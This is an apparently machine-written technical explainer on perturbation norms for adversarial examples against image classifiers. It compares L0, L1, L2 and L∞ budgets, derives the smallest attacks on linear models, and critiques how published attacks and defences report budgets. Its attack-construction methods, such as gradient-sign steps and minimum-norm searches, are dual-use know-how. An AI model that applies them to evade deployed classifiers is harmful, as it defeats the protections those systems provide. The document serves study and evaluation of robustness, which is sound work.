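# Choosing a norm for adversarial perturbations: L2, its rivals, and what a small change means for feature data

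## What a perturbation norm measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might take a photograph that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories) labels correctly, and change some pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations of such attacks to 2004, when the targets were simple spam filters. It credits the name "adversarial examples" to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who found such alterations for neural networks that classify images (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013).

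Researchers need to define what counts as a small perturbation before they can compare two attacks or test a defence. They usually do this by choosing a norm, a rule that turns all the changes in a perturbation into a single number for its size. Several norms are in common use, and the larger of two perturbations under one norm can be the smaller under another. The Euclidean norm, written L2, is among the most popular, but researchers disagree about whether it should be.

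### Inputs as lists of numbers

A model receives its input as a list of numbers called features. A feature might be the brightness of one pixel, a loan applicant's age, or a yes/no flag stored as 1 or 0. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, one per pixel, while a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue.

If x is the original input and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation δ is the difference x′ − x. It has one entry per feature, which is positive where the attacker raised the feature, negative where the attacker lowered it, and zero where nothing changed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard definition: x + δ is an adversarial example if the size of δ under a chosen norm is at most some limit ε and the model's answer at x + δ differs from the true label. The definition has to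 include the norm and the limit because the same model at the same input can have adversarial examples under one norm and limit and none under another.

For a perturbation with n entries, the four usual measures are:

- L0 = the number of entries that are not zero
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L1, L2 and L∞ belong to one family, the Lp norms. An Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. L1 uses p = 1, and L2, the straight-line distance, uses p = 2. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm is L∞, which equals the largest absolute change.

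L0 is called a norm only by custom. A norm must meet three conditions: only the all-zero vector has size zero, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its size by that number's absolute value. L0 fails the third condition, because halving every change in δ leaves L0 the same. For the same reason, a limit on L0 doesn't limit how far each chosen feature moves; only the range of legal values does. For images, L0 can count either pixels or features. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, and counted pixels for L0. An attack that alters all three colour values of one pixel therefore scores 1 on their count and 3 on a count of features.

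### Two changes to a hundred features

Suppose an input has 100 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the pixels of a 10 by 10 greyscale image. Change A moves every feature by 0.1. Change B moves a single feature by 1, its full range, and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 features, each by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: one feature, by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

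Change A, which alters 100 coordinates by 0.1 each, has an L2 norm of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, the same as change B, which alters one coordinate by 1. In L1, A is ten times as large as B, while in L∞, B is ten times as large as A. An attacker limited to 0.5 in L∞ could therefore make change A but not B, and one limited to 5 in L1 could make B but not A. These comparisons don't depend on the model or the data.

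*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), a paper on L1 attacks, contrasts L∞, which limits every feature independently, with L1, which sets one shared budget that an attacker may distribute unevenly. L2 also sets a shared budget, but each further unit of change to a feature uses more of it the more that feature has already changed, whereas under L1 each unit uses the same amount.

If an attacker moves k features by the same amount a, then L1 is ka, L∞ is a, and L2 is √(k × a²) = a√k. An attacker who halves each change can therefore move four times as many features with the same L2. Change B moves one feature by 1. Moving four features by 0.5, sixteen by 0.25, or a hundred by 0.1, as in change A, also gives an L2 of exactly 1. With L1 fixed, halving each change allows only twice as many features, while L∞ doesn't depend on how many features move.

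This happens because L2 squares each change. Moving an untouched feature by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum of squares, while increasing a feature's change from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.19, nineteen times as much. In L1, both steps add 0.1. The same total change therefore has a much smaller L2 norm when the attacker spreads it over many features. If B's total of 1 were spread over all 100 features, at 0.01 each, its L2 norm would fall from 1 to 0.1.

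Carlini and Wagner correctly note that L2 "can remain small when there are many small changes to many pixels", but it still grows with √k when k features change by the same amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and moving every one of them by a barely visible 0.01 gives an L2 of about 3.9, nearly four times the L2 of flipping one feature from 0 to 1. L2 penalises many small changes less than L1 does, but more than L∞ does.

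### How many features carry the change

A and B have the same L2 but differ in effective support, which is a perturbation's L1 squared divided by its L2 squared. For A this is 10²/1² = 100, and for B it is 1²/1² = 1. The effective support equals k when an attacker changes k features by equal amounts, and falls between 1 and the number of features changed when the amounts differ. Doubling δ doesn't change it, because the numerator and denominator both grow fourfold, so it describes the shape of a perturbation independently of its size.

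L0 also counts changed features, but tiny changes can increase it greatly. Adding 0.001 to each of the other 99 features in change B raises L0 from 1 to 100, while L2 is still 1 to four decimal places. The effective support is about 1.2, which is surely a more useful count. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012), a paper on reconstructing signals from few measurements, favours effective support for this reason. For a vector with k large entries and many small ones, it is near k, while L0 equals the total number of entries. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) places effective support in a family of counts that runs from L0 to L1 divided by L∞. All of them give 100 for A and 1 for B, and they differ only when the changed features change by different amounts.

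*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) suggests that a fixed norm leaves a good deal of room for perturbations of different shapes. The researchers took three existing L1 attacks on image classifiers, held the L1 limit fixed, and gradually tightened a cap on how far any single feature could move. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of 32/255 or lower (on the 0–1 scale) preserved a median 97% of the attacks' original success. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the median effective support nearly tripled. For the APGD attack against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%, while effective support rose more than eightfold.

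The 97% is less impressive than it looks because Shirian and colleagues chose, for each combination, the tightest cap that kept at least 95%. The informative result is how tight those caps were. Results for adversarially trained models were more mixed, but those for ordinary models show fairly clearly that the L1 limit fixed the total amount an attacker could change while leaving a wide choice of where to change it.

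### A limit set in advance, or a quantity to minimise

One way attacks use a norm is to limit the size of the perturbation. In a fixed-budget attack, the researcher chooses a budget, ε, beforehand, and the attack searches for any perturbation within it that changes the model's answer. A perturbation well under the budget counts no more than one that uses all of it. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, takes repeated small steps that increase the model's error and, after each step, moves the result back within the budget if it has gone over.

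A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong label, with no set budget. Szegedy and colleagues posed this as minimising the L2 norm of the perturbation, subject to the model giving a particular wrong label and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss on the wrong label (a measure of how far the model was from giving it), and searched over the weight. This kind of procedure finds a change that works, but a smaller one may exist.

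The two uses are closely related through the local robust radius, which Zhao defines as the smallest size of change to an input that alters the model's answer. Zhao calls the input robust at ε when this radius exceeds ε. (The next section covers the exact formula for the radius of a linear model.) If a minimum-norm attack finds a successful change of size 0.7, the radius is at most 0.7. If a fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.5 finds nothing, the radius might still be below 0.5, because the search may have missed a successful change. Ruling that out requires a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation in the allowed set.

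That allowed set is the threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. A norm and a budget often define most of the threat model, but seldom all of it. The one in Shirian and colleagues' experiments includes a limit on L1, a cap on each feature, and a requirement that the altered image still consist of legal pixel values. Such definitions do not establish whether the allowed changes are the ones that matter to a human observer. Zhao calls the set of all perturbations within a norm limit "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity", and Carlini and Wagner declined to name a best distance.

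### Reading a reported number

An L2 of 1.7 means nothing until one knows the scale of the inputs. Carlini and Wagner measure on the range from 0 to 1, so that turning one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off has an L2 of 1. Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the same change has an L2 of 255. L1 and L∞ grow by the same factor, which is why authors who work on the 0–1 scale so often write budgets as fractions such as 8/255. L0 and effective support do not depend on the choice. (All of this takes for granted that the features share one scale, as pixels do and as age and income do not.)

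The number of features matters too. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root mean square, which is L2 divided by √n, where n is the number of pixels. For one simple classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the smallest distortions they found averaged 0.062. Since √784 is 28, that corresponds to an L2 of about 1.74, or about 443 on the 0–255 scale. A careless reader could mistake these three figures for very different attacks. Carlini and Wagner add to the confusion by calling L2 the "root-mean-square" distance, although their formula does not divide by n.

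The two conventions can rank perturbations in opposite orders. For AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies colour photographs, Szegedy and colleagues give an average distortion of 0.0065, roughly a tenth of the figure for digits. If they used the same formula, and if the images had the 150,528 features of a 224-by-224 colour picture, the L2 norm is about 2.5, which is larger than the 1.74 for digits even though each feature moved less on average.

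Most comparisons of defences report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, within a stated norm and budget. A minimum-norm attack provides an estimate for every budget ε at once, by counting the correctly classified inputs whose smallest successful change was larger than ε. Because attacks can miss successful changes, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it.

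The usual way to raise that score is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training inputs during training and teaches the model to label them correctly anyway. Zhao describes this as a two-layer problem. The inner layer searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer layer adjusts the model to withstand it. NIST lists adversarial training among the more resilient defences, but notes that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. The developer must also choose a norm and a budget for the inner search, and that norm may differ from the one an attacker or a later evaluator uses.

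## How the norm sets the size and shape of the smallest attack

The smallest successful perturbation is different under each norm. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, an exact formula gives the size of that perturbation and how much it changes each feature. For a neural network, the same formula is approximately correct for small perturbations.

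### The smallest change for a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes a score m = w·x + b for an input x, where w is the vector of weights, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant. It gives one label when m is positive and the other when m is negative. The inputs with m = 0 form the decision boundary. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by w·δ, so the perturbed input reaches the boundary when w·δ = −m.

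Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q × ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖δ‖p is the Lp norm of the perturbation and ‖w‖q is the Lq norm of the weights. The attacker needs the left side to equal |m|, so ‖δ‖p must be at least |m| / ‖w‖q. Some perturbation always achieves this minimum, which gives the formula:

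smallest Lp change that reaches the boundary = |m| / ‖w‖q

Lq is the dual norm of Lp. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of a vector as the largest absolute dot product it can have with any vector of size at most 1. The dual norm of the weights is therefore the most that one unit of perturbation can move the score. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, so the smallest L∞ attack depends on the sum of all the absolute weights, while the smallest L1 attack depends only on the largest absolute weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the general formula to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis.

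Zhao describes this distance as a normalised margin, which is the score divided by a measure of the size of the weights. The division matters because multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger without moving the boundary. A large score is therefore not evidence of robustness unless we also know the size of the weights.

The formula also covers attacks with a fixed budget ε. Such an attack can lower a positive score by at most ε‖w‖q, so it cannot change the label if m is larger than that. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the L∞ version for logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. It shows that adversarial training of such a model is the same as ordinary training with the correct label's score reduced by ε‖w‖₁.

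### Where the change goes

L∞ limits each feature separately, so the smallest attack moves every feature with nonzero weight by the same amount, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero.

Under L1, a unit of change counts the same on every feature, so the attacker puts the whole change on the feature with the largest absolute weight, where it moves the score most. If several features tie, any split among them works equally well, so the smallest L1 attack need not be sparse.

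Under L2, each further unit of change to a feature adds to the squared norm in proportion to how far that feature has already moved. An attacker who changes only the feature with the largest weight would therefore soon do better by moving another one a little. The smallest attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature with twice the weight moves twice as far.

The smallest Lp attack changes each feature in proportion to its absolute weight raised to the power q − 1, and the three cases above follow this rule. For L∞, q is 1, so the power is zero and every feature changes by the same amount. For L2, the power is one, so each change is proportional to the absolute weight. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature with the largest absolute weight.

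*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the same distance geometrically, as the radius at which a ball growing around the input first touches the boundary. An L∞ ball is a cube, and if no weight is zero, it first touches at a corner, where every feature has changed by the same amount. An L1 ball has its corners on the axes, where only one feature has changed. An L2 ball is round and first touches where a line from the input meets the boundary at a right angle.

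### A worked example with four features

Suppose w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and an input has a score of 1.8. The weights have an L1 norm of 9, an L2 norm of √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, and an L∞ norm of 4. The smallest attacks therefore have sizes 1.8/9 = 0.2 in L∞, 1.8/5 = 0.36 in L2, and 1.8/4 = 0.45 in L1. Because the score and all four weights are positive, the attacks only decrease feature values.

| Attack that is smallest in | Change to each feature | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Effective support |
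|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| L2 | −0.288, −0.144, −0.144, −0.072 | 0.648 | 0.36 | 0.288 | 3.24 |
| L1 | −0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |

Each of these changes lowers the score by exactly 1.8. For the L2 attack, the sum is 4 × 0.288 + 2 × 0.144 + 2 × 0.144 + 0.072 = 1.8. A slightly larger change in the same direction would cross the boundary.

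The L2 attack lies between the other two in shape, but it is closer to the L∞ attack, with an effective support of 3.24 out of a possible 4. This isn't a general property of L2. The smallest L2 attack is a multiple of w, so it always has the same effective support as the weights. If the weights were (5, 0, 0, 0), L2 would change one feature, and if they were equal, it would change all four equally. **L2 neither forces an attack to spread nor forces it to concentrate.**

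The formula assumes that the attacker can move each feature any distance. Suppose that features can't go below 0 and that the first one starts at 0.3. The L1 attacker can lower it by only 0.3, which takes 1.2 off the score, and must remove the other 0.6 by lowering a feature of weight 2 by 0.3. The total L1 change rises from 0.45 to 0.6. Such limits affect concentrated attacks most, because those need the largest movement in a single feature.

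### From linear models to neural networks

A neural network's score usually changes almost linearly over a short enough distance, so the gradient g, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature, can take the place of the fixed weights w. If f(x) is the score, then f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ, and the smallest Lp attack has size roughly |f(x)| / ‖g‖q.

With more than two classes, an attacker can make this estimate for each wrong label, using the score gap between that label and the current one, and the gap's gradient. The nearest wrong label may depend on the norm. Suppose one wrong label has a gap of 1.8 with gradient (4, 2, 2, 1), and another has a gap of 1.5 with gradient (5, 0, 0, 0). The second label is nearer in L2, where the distances are 0.36 and 0.3, but the first is nearer in L∞, where they are 0.2 and 0.3.

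For an attack with a fixed budget, the best single step under the linear approximation also depends on the norm. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *When cheap gradients fail* that the best L2 step follows the gradient itself, while the best steps in other norms generally do not. The best L∞ step moves every feature by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for logistic regression with two classes. When they applied it to a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

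For networks, a single step can be badly wrong because the gradient changes along the way. For example, let the score be 1 − t² for a single feature t, with the input at t = 0.1. The score there is 0.99 and the gradient is −0.2, so the formula puts the boundary 4.95 away, although it is only 0.9 away, at t = 1. At t = 0 the gradient is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. The formula can also underestimate the distance, when a score falls steeply at first and then levels off before reaching zero.

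*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reduces this problem by repeating the calculation. It takes the smallest step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, computes the gradient again at the new point, and continues until the label changes. It also enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the result crosses the boundary. The main version minimises L2, but the paper also gives the steps for other Lp norms. The method is greedy and may miss the smallest change. In the example of 1 − t², it would overshoot on its first step and stop there, with a change more than five times as large as necessary.

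In their experiments, this procedure's average L2 perturbation was about a fifth as long as the fast gradient sign method's for one classifier of handwritten digits, and about a twenty-fifth as long for GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs. Part of this gap comes from the failure of the linear approximation, and part from how they compared the attacks. They measured both in L2, although a sign step is the best shape for L∞. They also gave every image the same ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so many images received a bigger change than they needed.

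The difference in shape probably explains only a small part of it. If the entries of a gradient follow a bell curve, a sign step has to be only about 25% longer in L2 than the best L2 step to move the score equally far. On some datasets, the single-step method could not fool the network on every image even with a very large ε, which is a clearer sign of non-linearity. A large enough sign step always fools a linear classifier with any non-zero weights if nothing limits the range of the features.

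Li and colleagues provide further evidence from ordinary image networks that they trained as a baseline for quantum ones. A single gradient step succeeded on 16% to 67% of inputs, depending on the dataset and image size, while Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack succeeded on 86% to 100%. The iterative attack penalises the size of the perturbation instead of fixing a limit, so the two attacks' perturbations may have differed in size. Still, a gap this wide seems unlikely if the networks were close to linear over the distances involved.

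### What happens as the number of features grows

Consider a linear classifier with d features, equal positive weights, and an L2 weight norm of 1. Each weight is then 1/√d, the L1 norm of the weights is √d, and their L∞ norm is 1/√d. For an input with a positive score m, the smallest attacks are:

- L2: m
- L∞: m/√d
- L1: m√d

With m = 0.5 and 3,072 features, the attacker needs an L2 change of 0.5, an L∞ change of about 0.009, or an L1 change of about 27.7. With the 150,528 features of a 224-by-224 colour image, the L2 figure stays the same, but the L∞ figure falls to 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. The model is now far more fragile in L∞ and far more robust in L1, while its robustness in L2 is unchanged.

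All three results describe the same attack, because when the weights are equal, changing every feature by the same amount gives the smallest attack in each norm (in L1 it ties with every other split). Each feature moves by m/√d, and adding up d of these changes gives an L1 size of m√d. How the attack's size scales with d therefore depends on the norm.

The √d factors come from the equal weights. If a single feature carried all the weight, the smallest attack would have size m in all three norms, however many other features there were. In general, the smallest L∞ attack equals the smallest L2 attack divided by the square root of the weights' effective support, so adding features helps an L∞ attacker only to the extent that the model uses them. In the four-feature example, this gives 0.36/√3.24 = 0.36/1.8 = 0.2, as before.

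Goodfellow and colleagues say that the score change under a fixed L∞ budget can grow linearly with the number of features, d. They hold the average absolute weight constant, so the L2 norm of the weights also grows as features are added. If that norm is held at 1 instead, the change grows only as √d. Both results are correct, and which one applies to a model depends on how its weights change with the size of its input.

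The small changes must also push the score in the same direction. If each feature in the equal-weight model moved up or down by ε at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by about ε. The coordinated attack moves it by ε√d, about 55 times as far with 3,072 features, although the two perturbations have the same size in every norm. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training inputs did little to protect a network against sign-step attacks. Its error rate on these attacks was 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89% for a normally trained network and 18% for one with adversarial training.

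### Converting one budget into another

For a perturbation with d features, the norms always satisfy these limits:

- L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √d × L∞
- L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √d × L2

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. Researchers often test models on it with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit. The next table gives the same comparison for two common budgets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

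| Data and budget | Features | Largest L1 | Largest L2 | Largest change to one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 784 | 235 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No L2 budget exactly matches an L∞ budget of 8/255, because the L∞ budget allows a cube of perturbations and an L2 budget allows a ball. The largest ball that fits inside the cube has a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, and the smallest one that covers the cube has a radius of 1.74. At any radius in between, the ball allows some concentrated changes that the cube excludes and misses some spread-out changes that the cube contains. Matching the volumes gives a radius of about 0.84, which still allows a change of 0.84 to one value and rules out the cube's corners.

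One could also match the budgets by how far they can move a classifier's score. For a linear classifier with weights w, an L∞ budget ε∞ can move the score by ε∞‖w‖₁, and an L2 budget ε₂ can move it by ε₂‖w‖₂. The L∞ budget is therefore stronger when the effective support of the weights, (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)², exceeds (ε₂/ε∞)². For the two CIFAR-10 budgets, this threshold is about 254 of the 3,072 values. If the weights are equal, the L∞ attacker can move the score about 3.5 times as far as the L2 attacker, but if only one weight is nonzero, the L2 attacker can move it 16 times as far. The same rule applies to a network's gradient as long as the linear approximation holds.

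This gives an exact conversion for any one linear model. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show that changing the norm rescales the distances from all inputs to the boundary without changing the shape of their distribution. The scaling factor is a ratio of two norms of the weights, so it differs between models, and a non-linear model may have no single factor. Applying one model's conversion to two others can therefore rank their robustness in the wrong order. Risse and colleagues also know of no published reasons for the standard budgets on many datasets.

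### Scaling an L2 budget with √d

The meaning of a fixed L2 budget also depends on the number of features. Suppose we double an image's width and height by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of copies, and do the same to a perturbation. The image and the perturbation look the same, but there are four times as many features, so the perturbation's L2 norm doubles. Its L1 norm quadruples, and its L∞ norm stays the same.

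Li and colleagues, who compare image classifiers with different numbers of input features, set their L2 budget at κ√d, where d is the number of features and κ is a constant. One of their two justifications is that if no feature moves by more than κ, the L2 norm can't exceed κ√d, so this budget covers every attack whose changes are individually too small to notice. But the budget also allows much larger changes to a few features. With 784 features, an attacker could move a single feature by 28κ. If κ marks the limit of what people can see, many perturbations within the budget will be visible.

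Their other justification compares the attack with natural noise. If every feature has independent Gaussian noise (random error that follows a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the L2 norm of the noise is close to σ√d, and very close in high dimensions. With 3,072 features, their formulas put it within about 4.4% of σ√d at least 90% of the time. A detector that checks only the L2 norm therefore can't distinguish an attack of that length from ordinary noise. Matching the noise is a reasonable way to set the size of a budget when sensor noise is the relevant comparison, but it is a poor guide to harm. In the equal-weight model, noise of this length typically moves the score by about σ, while an attack of the same length can move it by σ√d.

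How the budget ε scales with d also affects the results. Li and colleagues estimate that the number of measurements an attacker needs to find a useful gradient for a quantum classifier grows in proportion to εd². The number therefore grows as d² if the budget is fixed, and as d^2.5 if the budget is κ√d. Someone who compares the two rates without checking how each budget was set could wrongly read the gap as a difference in security.

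### Were the L2 attacks weaker because they spread?

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attribute a weak attack to the shape of L2. Their system looks for defects in photographs of manufactured products by comparing small patches of each photograph with patches from a few normal examples. They attacked it separately with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 64/255. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a random defective image as more suspicious than a random normal one. With their defence and four normal examples, the L∞ attack lowered AUROC by 17 to 28 percentage points across three datasets, while the L2 attack lowered it by only 3 to 5.

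They explain that the L2 attacker is weaker "at comparable nominal budgets" because L2 spreads the change across all pixels instead of letting each pixel change as much as possible. But the budgets aren't comparable, because the L∞ budget allows a change about 97 times longer in L2. A 448-by-448 colour image has 602,112 values, so the L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 length of up to (8/255) × √602,112, or about 24.3, while the L2 budget is 64/255, or about 0.25.

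Spread evenly, that L2 budget moves each value by about a twelfth of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale, while the L∞ attacker can move every value by eight levels. The L2 attacker could move only 64 values that far, about a ninth of one patch. By the rule for comparing budgets, the L∞ attack is stronger, to a linear approximation, whenever the gradient's effective support exceeds 64 of the 602,112 values, which it does unless the gradient is extraordinarily concentrated.

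L2 also doesn't force the attacker to spread the change. The L2 budget would allow a change of 64 levels to a single value, eight times what the L∞ budget allows. An L2 attack spreads the change when the gradient is spread over many values, and this attack's objective makes that more likely by averaging scores over all normal patches and all defective ones. Khan and Krawczyk's general attack formula also takes sign steps, which move every value with a non-zero gradient equally, and then shrinks the result to fit the budget. If they used those steps for the L2 attack too, the steps would also have spread the change. They are right that each pixel moved less under L2, but the far smaller budget is enough to explain it. An L2 budget closer to 24 would have been a much fairer test.

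## The case for L2, the Euclidean norm

Most of the arguments for L2 are mathematical. L2 is easy to optimise, it matches ordinary geometric distance, it doesn't change when the axes are rotated, and adding random noise to inputs can certify a model's robustness to L2 perturbations. These are good reasons for researchers to use L2, but they aren't evidence of what real attackers do.

### Two early L2 attacks

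Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2 in 2013 without comparing it with other norms. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from past gradients and keeps each variable within set limits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, they report a root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 on 784-pixel images of digits. Multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, gives an L2 norm of about 1.62.

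Random noise of roughly that length barely changes the error rate. In a related experiment, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.062 fooled such a network on every test image, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 gave an error rate of 2.2%, compared with 2% on unaltered images. An L2 bound limits the size of a perturbation, but the effect on the network depends mostly on the perturbation's direction.

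Carlini and Wagner built a stronger L2 attack. To make a network give an image x the label t, they look for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × f(x′)

Here f(x′) is the gap between the highest score of any other label and the score of t, or zero once t has the highest score. The constant c sets how much reaching t matters relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search settles near the original image without changing the label, and if c is too large, it reaches t with a bigger change than necessary. They use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they write it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w instead.

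The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives its mean L2 on the 0–1 scale, with DeepFool for comparison. (For ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest labels.)

| Label the attack must reach | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong label | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Random wrong label | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Hardest wrong label | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool, any wrong label | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

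We can use these numbers to test Carlini and Wagner's remark that L2 can stay small when many pixels change slightly. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, the L1 norm is 30.7, the L∞ norm is 0.01, and the L2 norm is 0.55. The remark is correct compared with L1. But 0.55 is more than Carlini and Wagner needed, on average, to reach even the hardest label, so it isn't small for this network.

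Image files also store brightness in whole levels, which limits how many values an attacker can change within a given L2 distance. On the 0–255 scale, each altered value moves by at least one level and so adds at least 1 to the sum of squares. An L2 of 0.96 is about 245 on that scale, so it allows at most 245², or about 60,000, altered values. The ImageNet inputs in their experiments have 268,203 values, so this is about 22% of the image.

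### Optimisation and projection

The squared L2 norm of a perturbation δ has a simple gradient, 2δ. Minimising it therefore pulls each feature back in proportion to how far that feature has moved, and the pull varies smoothly with the perturbation.

The other norms are harder to minimise by gradient descent. L0 gives no useful gradient, because moving an already altered feature a little further leaves the count of altered features the same. L∞ depends only on the largest change. When Carlini and Wagner tried to minimise it directly, gradient descent reduced the largest change while another grew to replace it, then went back and forth between the two. They instead penalised every change above a threshold and gradually lowered the threshold. Their L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributes least after each run, until the L2 attack fails.

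L2 is also convenient for fixed-budget attacks, which have to bring a perturbation δ back within the budget ε when it grows too large. Under L2, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. With a budget of 1, for example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping any illegal pixel values afterwards cannot lengthen the perturbation, because the original pixels were legal. This is simpler than the procedure for L1, which has to find a common amount to subtract from the sizes of the changes, but L∞ is just as easy, since the attacker only has to cap the size of each change at ε.

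I don't think convenience should count for much in choosing a threat model. Once Carlini and Wagner had worked around the difficulty of optimising L0 and L∞, their attacks under those norms also succeeded on every image. So a weak result under a norm that is hard to optimise may reflect a weak attack.

### Distance to the boundary

The smallest L2 attack on a linear classifier follows the perpendicular to the decision boundary, and DeepFool repeats that step for networks with curved boundaries. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the resulting distance is also useful for measuring a model's robustness.

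DeepFool can also calculate such a distance with other norms, but L2 has the ordinary geometry of angles and perpendiculars, which makes the calculation easier to picture and analyse.

DeepFool's main robustness measure also avoids two of the problems with raw L2 figures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image, then average these ratios. The average for GoogLeNet is 0.0019, so a perturbation with about 0.2% of the image's L2 norm was enough to fool it on average. The ratio is the same on the 0–1 and 0–255 scales, and it doesn't change if every pixel is copied into a two-by-two block. However, the same perturbation gives a smaller ratio on a bright image than on a dark one. The ratio also depends on whether the researcher has subtracted the average brightness first.

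### Rotation and hidden activations

L2 is the only Lp norm that stays the same however we rotate the axes. For example, a 45-degree rotation can change a perturbation's coordinates from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71). Its L2 norm is still 1, but L0 rises from 1 to 2, L1 rises from 1 to 1.41, and L∞ falls from 1 to 0.71. With d features, a rotation can turn a change to one feature into equal-sized changes to all d, which multiplies L1 by √d and divides L∞ by √d.

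This argument is weak for pixels, because each pixel axis has a meaning, the brightness at one place in the picture. It still has one use there, because the cosine transform in JPEG compression, suitably scaled, preserves L2. An L2 budget therefore allows the same perturbations whether we describe them by pixels or by frequencies.

The argument is much stronger for the numbers inside a network. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a single hidden unit with those that most strongly activated a random combination of units, and found that the images in each set shared recognisable features. They also cite evidence that word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words, are stable only up to a rotation. If the axes are arbitrary, L0, L1 and L∞ budgets depend on an arbitrary choice that does not affect an L2 budget.

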